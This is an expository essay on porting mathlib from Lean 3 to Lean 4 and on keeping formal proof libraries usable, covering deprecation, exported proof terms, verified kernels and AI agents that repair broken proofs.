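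By June, Arthur Paulino was calling metaprogramming the bottleneck on the community's side. Few people had learned to program in Lean 4, so community members were writing a book on metaprogramming while they ported the tactics. In July 2022 de Moura announced that contributors would port the more than 40,000 lines of extensions by hand that summer. Four mathlib maintainers, who approve changes to the library, would work on the port as contractors, one of them full-time. On September 1, Smith (2022), the Lean project's programme manager at Microsoft, opened a discussion channel for nine volunteers and their mentors.

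Porting the tactics took longer than the summer. In mid-October Floris van Doorn still worried that missing tactics would soon hold up the porting of files. By November the major tactics were done or under review, but many minor ones remained.

### Porting file by file

The port of the mathematics itself began around October 18, 2022. That day Kim Morrison, a mathlib maintainer, explained the procedure in *proposal for marking files as frozen* (Morrison, 2022) and wrote that file-by-file porting would start soon. Contributors submitted their first files within a day or so. Buzzard had been "waiting for this day for years". On November 11, Morrison told the wider community in *mathlib4 porting status* (Morrison, 2022) that porting had started and asked for many more volunteers.

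Contributors ran a script that listed the files whose imports had all been ported, most widely used first. `logic.basic` topped the list because 2,563 other files depended on it. A contributor claimed a file, downloaded its draft, repaired it and submitted it to mathlib4 for review. After reviewers accepted it, someone marked the old file in mathlib3 as synchronized. From then on, anyone who changed the old file had to make the same change in mathlib4. Joe Hendrix had proposed a stricter rule in January 2021, under which nobody could change a file once its port had begun.

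Contributors were supposed to copy the existing library without improving it. Johannes Hölzl used to warn that anyone who tried to port and redesign a library at the same time would fail at both. When a faithful copy did not work, contributors found a workaround and left a porting note.

The order of imports limited how much extra volunteers could help. Morrison estimated roughly that if each file took three days, reaching any file would take three days for each unported step below it. The basic topology of the real numbers was 75 steps up, or about eight months away. Commelin then found a chain of 162 files ending at the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a result in probability. At that rate, the chain alone would have taken 16 months.

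Contributors finished the port a little over eight months after that date. Morrison had allowed for this, since people could prepare several files in a chain at the same time. The chain also contained many imports that Morrison thought dubious, and Anne Baanen offered to reorganize one of its central files. Rearranging the library could shorten the chain, but better tools could not have removed the limit it set.

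### A library that kept changing

Buzzard asked in October whether the maintainers could freeze all of mathlib3. Carneiro thought this would be "hugely disruptive", so most of the old library stayed open to changes during the port. Joseph Myers immediately saw the danger that a file could change after mathport had made its draft but before anyone marked it as synchronized. The published drafts were already nine days old. The community therefore began to record the exact version of mathlib3 that each ported file matched.

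This made missing changes visible, but people still had to copy them across. In April 2023, 55 files had changes in mathlib3 that were not yet in mathlib4, according to *New policy regarding mathlib3 PRs that touch ported files* (Morrison, 2023). These missing changes often blocked the port of files further up. Until the number of files fell to 20, the maintainers would accept a change to a ported file only if it helped the port or if its author had no earlier changes still waiting to be copied.

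Yaël Dillies, a frequent contributor, replied, "Well, I guess I'm out..." Dillies was already copying changes to mathlib4 the morning after they reached mathlib3. Massot's advice was to stop modifying mathlib3. David Loeffler complained that he was being blamed for editing a file nobody had ported, because the list counted an attempt abandoned two months before. Eric Wieser agreed that unfinished ports should count separately, but thought the real bottleneck was a shortage of reviewers. He was probably right, since the list fell from 55 files to 17 within 48 hours, and a single pull request by Dillies, which had waited for review over Easter, accounted for 21 files. By April 12 only ten remained.

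### Finishing the port

*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) puts the port at about a million lines in ten months, or roughly a dozen files a day. That rate implies roughly 3,500 files, which is consistent with the 2,563 that depended on `logic.basic` in October 2022. The number of people who worked on the port is less certain. A little over 300 had write access to the mathlib repository when it began, but not all of them took part. June 2023 was probably the busiest month. In a discussion started by Ballard (2024), Edward van de Meent noted that it had come within one change of a record that mathlib did not set until October 2024, its first month with more than 1,000 merged pull requests.

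On June 22, 2023, Kudryashov announced on behalf of the maintainers that more than 90 per cent of mathlib was in Lean 4. Authors had until the end of July 14 to get their mathlib3 pull requests ready for review. The maintainers would label any later ones "too-late", but leave them open so that their authors could move them to mathlib4. Pull requests that met the deadline might also have to move to mathlib4, because the maintainers preferred to review a new file once, in Lean 4, instead of twice.

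The last few per cent of the port involved less work than the figure suggests. On June 26, Commelin (2023) noted in *porting "unneeded" files* that the remaining unported files were increasingly ones that nobody needed or whose contents were already in Std4, Lean 4's standard library. He proposed using the `#noalign` command to tell mathport that the old names of unneeded declarations had no counterpart.

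On July 22, 2023, Morrison and the other maintainers tagged both repositories "port-complete", marking the last point where the two libraries matched. Contributors could now reorganize mathlib4 without matching the old library. In *Mathlib is open for refactoring!*, Morrison (2023) wrote, "I'm somewhat amazed that we got there!" Quite a few pull requests that had met the July deadline were still waiting to go into mathlib3 and then mathlib4, and much of the documentation still needed updating for Lean 4.

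## What does the move show about keeping formal libraries usable?

When the port ended, mathlib4 contained well over 5,000 porting notes, comments marking workarounds. Pietro Monticone sorted them in early 2024. A year later, Anne Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin dealt with more than two thirds of them in three months, and roughly 1,500 remained in August 2025. According to Baanen and colleagues, many notes had become obsolete because Lean 4 had gained new features since the port.

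That count leaves out the workarounds nobody wrote down. In some situations, Lean 4's `simp` would use a lemma only if the user put extra parentheses around its name. In *Lean 4 port* (Massot, 2023), Eric Wieser suspected that many people who didn't know this trick had worked around the problem another way without leaving a note.

Some code that contributors had copied faithfully also suited Lean 4 badly. Mathlib had a single class for ordered commutative monoids, which combined an operation, an order and the rules connecting them. This design worked in Lean 4, so it needed no porting note, but Lean's search for the operation also went through all the ordered structures. Yuyang Zhao later split such classes into separate parts for the algebra, the order and the connection between them, which cut type class search time by 20 per cent and mathlib's compilation time by 6 per cent.

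### Projects outside mathlib

People who had built their own projects on mathlib had to port them too. Mathport could produce drafts, but they had to find their own volunteers.

Massot's sphere eversion project contains a formal proof that one can turn a sphere inside out without creasing it, if the surface may pass through itself. Kudryashov ran mathport on the project on July 16, 2023, and 61 of its 86 files compiled by September 1. Massot found that most of mathport's drafts were easy to repair and took "patience but very little thinking".

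The differential geometry was much harder. Its proofs relied on `mfld_simps`, a named collection of lemmas about manifolds, so one call to `simp` could involve 20 to 50 lemmas. When such a call failed in Lean 4, Massot could not easily tell which lemmas it had used in Lean 3, because the tool that normally listed them printed only the name of the collection. Ruben Van de Velde repaired one proof by replacing the call with 14 explicit rewriting steps, after working out a suitable order in Lean 3.

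Massot paused in mid-September and resumed in late October, after de Moura had worked on `simp`. This time he ported all the definitions and statements first and wrote `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, wherever the repair was not obvious. On November 8 the whole project compiled with at most 44 gaps, and three days later he had filled them all. The port took almost four months, even though Massot knew Lean very well and Carneiro was writing tactics for him on request.

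By contrast, nobody planned to port the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a well-known Lean 3 project that had verified a theorem by Peter Scholze. Buzzard explained that the team had learned a better way to set up homological algebra while working on it. Joël Riou had since built that better version in mathlib, so anyone porting the project would first have to redo much of it. Carneiro still expected a port eventually, and Massot offered to bet against it. Massot seems to have had the better argument, since the most reusable part of the project was already reaching mathlib without a port.

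Smaller projects also had to wait. María Inés de Frutos-Fernández expected to port the work in *Formalizing Norm Extensions and Applications to Number Theory* once mathlib4 had everything the port required. In January 2024, de Frutos-Fernández and Nuccio Mortarino Majno di Capriglio presented about 8,000 more lines of Lean 3 in *A Formalization of Complete Discrete Valuation Rings and Local Fields* (2024). They had started when almost none of the prerequisites existed in Lean 4, but now planned to port the code and write all later work on the project in Lean 4.

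### Do old proofs stay proved?

A few weeks after the port ended, Carneiro wrote that Lean was unsuitable for "archival quality" work because "in a year you will have difficulty getting it to compile". He added that mathematics is supposed to "stay proved". Maarten Derickx opened the thread *scalability and maintainability* by quoting him (Derickx, 2023), and a long argument followed.

Mac Malone, who develops Lean's build tool, thought the criticism was misplaced. A Lean project records the exact version of Lean and of every library it uses, so anyone can download those versions and rebuild the project. One of Malone's own projects still compiled after two years. Carneiro answered that two years was not long. He compared Lean with Metamath, a proof system whose file format has hardly changed and has many independent checkers. People can check today's Metamath library with software from 20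 years ago, and today's software can also check the library as it was then.

Martin Dvořák defended Lean by arguing that one can always find out exactly which definitions an old Lean proof used, whereas the meaning of a term in an old paper may have changed. Commelin added that porting old Lean might be easier than porting old paper mathematics. Carneiro thought they were exaggerating, since mathematicians routinely read papers that are 50 years old. He estimated that small incompatibilities appear after about two years in Lean, five in general compiler software and at least 20 in paper mathematics.

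Malone and Carneiro were partly talking about different things. Malone wanted to be able to confirm that a proof was correct, and recorded versions are enough for that as long as they can still be downloaded. Carneiro wanted to combine a proof from a four-year-old master's thesis with a lemma that had entered mathlib last month. Recorded versions don't help with that, because a single project can't mix two versions of mathlib.

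Keeping a formal library usable includes maintaining its downloads. By January 2024, the stored .olean files for Lean 3's mathlib had disappeared because nobody had read the warning email. One command for starting a Lean 3 project had also stopped working because it assumed that the latest Lean was Lean 3. In *Backward compatibility* (Kudryashov, 2023), Carneiro called the speed of the decay "a bit scary". Massot replied that only the stored files were decaying, and other users discussed how to regenerate them. Still, these problems arose within six months of the port and affected one of the best-known libraries of formal proofs.

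### Three ways a proof stops compiling

A change of language, like the one from Lean 3 to Lean 4, is rare but can break every file at once. Lean 4's routine releases can also change how tactics and the elaborator behave, and mathlib's contributors keep reorganizing the library itself. Morrison wrote in 2023 that mathlib caused more breakage than Lean did and was "unlikely to get better".

Kudryashov gave an example of how small a disruptive change can be. Mathlib defines the set of all values f(a, b), where a comes from a set s and b from a set t. Its definition said that c belongs to this set if there are a and b such that a is in s, b is in t and f(a, b) = c. Kudryashov wanted it to say that there is an a in s for which there is a b in t with f(a, b) = c. Mathematically nothing changes. But a proof that unpacks the definition has to name its parts in order, and the order is different:

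```
⟨a, b, ha, hb, h⟩    -- old definition
⟨a, ha, b, hb, h⟩    -- proposed definition
```

Here `ha` and `hb` are the proofs that a is in s and b is in t. A project that used the first line would fail after the change, although its author had made no mistake and every name was still valid.

The best recent figures on how often upgrades break projects come from Lean Pool, an archive of 211 formalization projects that AI agents maintain. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, counted how many projects failed to compile after each upgrade, before any repairs. Versions marked "rc" are release candidates, published for testing before the final release.

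| Upgrade of Lean | Projects | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 75% |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 64% |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 70% |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 13% |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 2% |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 51% |

Half the projects failed in the last upgrade, although it only went from a release candidate to the final version of the same release. Lean Pool's agents upgrade mathlib along with Lean, so changes in mathlib may well explain this, but the table can't separate the effects of mathlib from those of Lean. It shows that, three years after the port, a typical project often needed repairs after an ordinary upgrade.

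Repairs are hardest in large projects whose files depend on one another. *Lean Refactor* (2026) tests a tool for shortening proofs. It compared Lean versions using only self-contained competition problems, because research projects would have failed to compile after a version change no matter how well the tool worked.

### Who repairs the old proofs?

Coq, now called Rocq, leaves most maintenance to each project's developers, but the Rocq Platform distributes sets of packages that work together. A user who stays within such a set gets a stable system. This causes delays, because a package can only join a new set once somebody has made it compatible.

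The maintainers of the Archive of Formal Proofs, which holds about 4.8 million lines written for the proof assistant Isabelle, keep accepted entries working as Isabelle changes. This central maintenance protects authors who have moved on to other things, but somebody else must repair proofs they did not write and may not understand. Isabelle's developers can also test automatically how a change to the system affects the projects that depend on it. Baanen and colleagues noted in 2025 that Lean had no similar tool yet.

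Mathlib takes central maintenance further by putting everything into one library with shared definitions. A contributor who changes a definition must repair every mathlib file that breaks before the change can be merged. Morrison found it "kind of amazing" to change something deep in mathlib and learn within minutes of a consequence in a distant subject. Authors therefore have good reason to get their work into mathlib, but in 2025 about 30 maintainers faced some 1,500 open pull requests, and Derickx had pointed out that code waiting for review goes out of date too.

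For projects that stay outside, mathlib's main remedy is deprecation. When contributors rename a theorem, they keep the old name for several months as an alias:

```
@[deprecated (since := "2025-08-01")]
alias old_name := new_name
```

A project that uses `old_name` still compiles, and its author sees a warning with the new name. For a renamed file, contributors leave a file under the old name that imports the new one. These steps take little effort and cover the most common changes. They can't help with Kudryashov's example, where a definition changed but kept its name. They also don't help when a contributor adds a lemma to those that `simp` uses automatically, which can change what `simp` does in somebody else's proof.

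Deprecation became normal practice only gradually. In December 2023, Kudryashov summed up the policy as "there is no compatibility". Tudor Achim, whose company Harmonic builds AI on top of mathlib, argued that most Lean mathematics would eventually be outside the library, so its core should be more stable. Kyle Miller replied that outside projects were then "more tolerated than supported". He didn't want contributors to avoid deep changes while they were still finding out whether all of mathematics could fit into one library, and suggested that the groups who needed stability should pay for it.

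As a compromise, Carneiro proposed that mathlib keep making breaking changes but give its users a program that repaired as much of their code as possible. The port had produced such a program, but only for Lean 3 code, so people got more help moving to the newest Lean 4 from Lean 3 than from an old version of Lean 4. Carneiro wondered whether the `#align` commands, which already matched old names with new ones, could fill this gap. Yaël Dillies pointed out that names can be reused. Suppose contributors rename lemma A to B, later add a different lemma called A, and then rename that one to C. In an old project, A could refer to the lemma now called B or the one now called C, depending on when the project was written. Metamath's contributors avoid this problem by keeping a dated list of every renaming. Carneiro suggested doing the same for mathlib, but somebody would have to keep the list accurate.

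### Lean since 2023

In August 2023, the month after the port finished, de Moura and Ullrich launched the Lean FRO, a non-profit that employs engineers to develop Lean. De Moura told Gigante that Lean had been a research project until then and that they now saw it as a product. The Lean FRO publishes a new version every month.

Mathlib's contributors keep a separate branch that follows Lean's nightly test versions, so they find most problems before the monthly release. If they need an ugly workaround, they mark it with an adaptation note, the successor to the porting note. If there is no simple workaround, they can set an option that restores Lean's old behaviour and adjust the code later. Carneiro explained that when a nightly version would require too many changes to mathlib, the contributors put the upgrade on hold and Lean's developers reconsider the new feature. This gives mathlib an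 influence over Lean that smaller projects lack.

The move to Lean 4 was one large migration, while monthly releases split the same kind of work into many small repairs. Massot's experience suggests that these are manageable. During the sphere eversion port, he never reran mathport and instead fixed whatever each new version of Lean and mathlib broke. Carneiro warned that this worked because Massot had kept up, and that someone who skipped several months would have a much harder time. A project falls behind when its author stops working on it. On Reservoir, several popular packages still build only on older Lean versions, including a companion to the textbook *Analysis I* that is seven releases behind.

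In its plans for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO promises to bring fundamental parts of the standard library close to stabilization. It will also keep working on tools that test how changes affect dependent projects. The more advanced parts of the library will continue to change rapidly.

### What an exported proof preserves

In the 2023 thread, Carneiro said that Lean 4's core logic had hardly changed since its beginning, while the front end changed all the time. Kayla Thomas then asked whether proofs could be archived in the kernel's language. Proof terms might therefore stay usable longer than the source text that produced them.

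Lean's users can now store and recheck terms quite easily. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the `lake check` command in version 4.35.0 exports a project's terms and checks them outside the normal build. It can run them through four additional kernels. One of these, con-leche, can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. It has a machine-checked proof of consistency, which AI wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision.

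Keeping exported terms has an advantage over keeping an old version of Lean. In the summer of 2026, AI agents found soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel. Someone who rebuilds an old project with its original version of Lean also gets that version's kernel and any bugs in it. But a newer kernel written by somebody else can check an exported term, even if the source no longer compiles. So exported terms can preserve the evidence that a theorem is true, perhaps better than the source does.

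Exported terms preserve much less of what people need to work with the theorem. Like binport's output, they lack notation and tactic steps, and Morrison saw little hope of turning terms back into anything recognizable. An exported theorem also keeps its old definitions. If mathlib has since redefined a concept, someone must prove that the old and new versions agree before using the theorem in a new project.

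A reader must also be able to tell what the term proves. De Moura told The Peterman Post that people worry an exported proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might really prove some trivial arithmetic, so some external kernels print the statements they have checked. Palomar, a registry run by the Lean FRO, publishes the exact statement of each result and the libraries it depends on. It keeps each checked version fixed, and authors who update their work must resubmit it.

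The export format also needs to last. Malone pointed out that Lean 3's format could not express some features of Lean 4. De Moura now wants binary formats and a way to recheck only what has changed, because the current approach can't handle the largest developments, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. Metamath's archive has lasted because people kept its format stable for decades, but Lean's developers have not yet settled on a format to keep.

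### Can AI do the repairs?

Much of the work described so far is repairing proofs whose statements have not changed, and AI is now very good at this. De Moura recalled wanting to change a Lean feature that someone else's proofs relied on. He did not know what the proofs were about, but he asked an AI to rewrite them without the feature, and it did, so he could make the change without immediately breaking the libraries. In 2018, he had left such repairs to users.

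At Lean Pool, agents do this for the whole archive. When a new version of Lean or mathlib appears, a program builds all the projects, assigns repair agents to those that fail, and collects the agents' patches for review. After the upgrade that broke 97 projects, the agents' first repairs were not enough, and some shared code needed further updates before the entire archive compiled again. The archive held over three million lines, about three times as many as mathlib had during the port, but the task was easier than the port because the projects were already in Lean 4 and most of their text could stay unchanged.

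*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how many coding agents, working in parallel, ported a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. A translator like mathport would not have been enough, because the two proof assistants differ in their libraries, their automation and how they represent many concepts. The port is strong evidence that changing languages no longer requires the kind of volunteer effort that mathlib needed in 2022 and 2023.

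AI systems also create migration work, because their training data goes out of date. Kudryashov asked in 2023 what would happen to an AI trained on an old version of mathlib. In *Porting between Lean versions* (Spitters, 2025), Fabian Glöckle described updating NuminaMath-Lean, a large collection of proofs, to a recent mathlib. Glöckle's script used mathlib's deprecation markers to replace old names with new ones throughout. Glöckle then looked for other common errors, fixed each kind everywhere at once, and stopped when further fixes were no longer worth the effort. Stopping there is sensible for training data, which can do without a few proofs, but an archive can't drop the theorems that are hardest to repair.

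Statements need more care than proofs because the kernel rejects a bad proof but may accept a correct proof of a theorem whose meaning an agent has changed. *Discover and Prove* (2026) reports on porting FIMO, a set of olympiad problems written in Lean 3. Many of the statements did not translate cleanly, so human annotators ported every problem and checked that it kept its meaning. They also found about 20 problems whose original formal statements did not match the intended mathematics.
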